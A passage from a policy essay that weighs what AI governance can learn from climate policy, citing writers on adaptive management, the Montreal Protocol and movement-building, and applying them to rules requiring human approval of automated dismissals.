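These standards would make review more expensive, so employers would resist them harder than they would resist a vague duty of oversight. They would also protect the reviewers' jobs and give the public better evidence that the reviews are worth paying for. The other provisions depend on these standards, because a schedule that leads to human approval in 2032, or a levy that pays for it, would achieve little if nobody reads the files.

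### Can AI governance learn from climate policy?

Much of the published case for borrowing from climate policy concerns politics more than technology. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that advocates should first build organisations and relationships so that stronger action becomes possible later. The *Resources* article applies to AI the economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument that even a small chance of climate catastrophe could justify strong policy. It also draws a lesson from coal and gas towns, which often support polluting industries that bring jobs and tax revenue. Local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of American data centre projects, and the article suggests that developers will have to share more of their gains.

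*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) borrows adaptive management from environmental agencies, which set a goal, watch how a changing system responds and adjust the rules. One way to apply this method to AI decisions would be to set an error rate that triggers a change in the rules.

The first objection to drawing lessons from climate policy is that much of it has gone badly. Schiff compares AI governance with the regimes for aviation, organic food, open-source software and climate, and finds that international AI governance most resembles the climate regime, with broad shared goals and little enforcement. He means the comparison to be unfavorable, since most countries have missed their climate targets. He adds that AI may differ so much from earlier technologies that "we may have the least to learn from precedent".

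The cases also differ in the benefits each technology promises. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner who spent the summer of 2026 reading about AI safety, points out that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. It is harder to persuade people to accept limits on a technology that promises so much. This objection applies more to limits on developing AI than to a rule that a person must confirm a dismissal, because that rule would not delay any cures.

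Writers disagree about whether AI has too many actors to control. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies, and suggests that AI might be the more tractable problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that AI involves more diverse actors, moves faster and brings more immediate competition. Both can be right about different rules. A law on frontier models has to reach only a few developers, while a limit on delegation has to reach every bank, insurer and employer that uses AI to make decisions, which makes it more comparable to limiting emissions.

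*The AI Risk Spectrum* also points to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a better environmental model than most climate agreements. The treaty succeeded with clear scientific agreement, available substitutes and money for poorer countries. For many automated decisions, the people who used to make them are a substitute, but they cost more than the automated system.

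The sharpest disagreement is about what sort of constituency to build. *Notes from the other existential risk* recommends a broad movement, arguing that climate disasters rarely produced change on their own and that attacks by AI agents will not either unless somebody keeps up the pressure. Leicht, who thought California's SB 1047 came too early, opposes a broad movement in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. He writes that campaigners need stable demands, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see the number of deaths, but AI safety has no comparable figure.

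Leicht's objection is weaker for limits on delegation. The demand that a person decide whether to dismiss a worker does not become obsolete with each new model, and regulators can count wrongful dismissals. Leicht prefers narrow groups with their own reasons to care, such as unions and artists. The Californian laws support that preference, since doctors and unions won limits that general concern about AI had not. But California's law on dismissals leaves out app drivers, which is the kind of drawback that worried Levin and colleagues about first beneficiaries.
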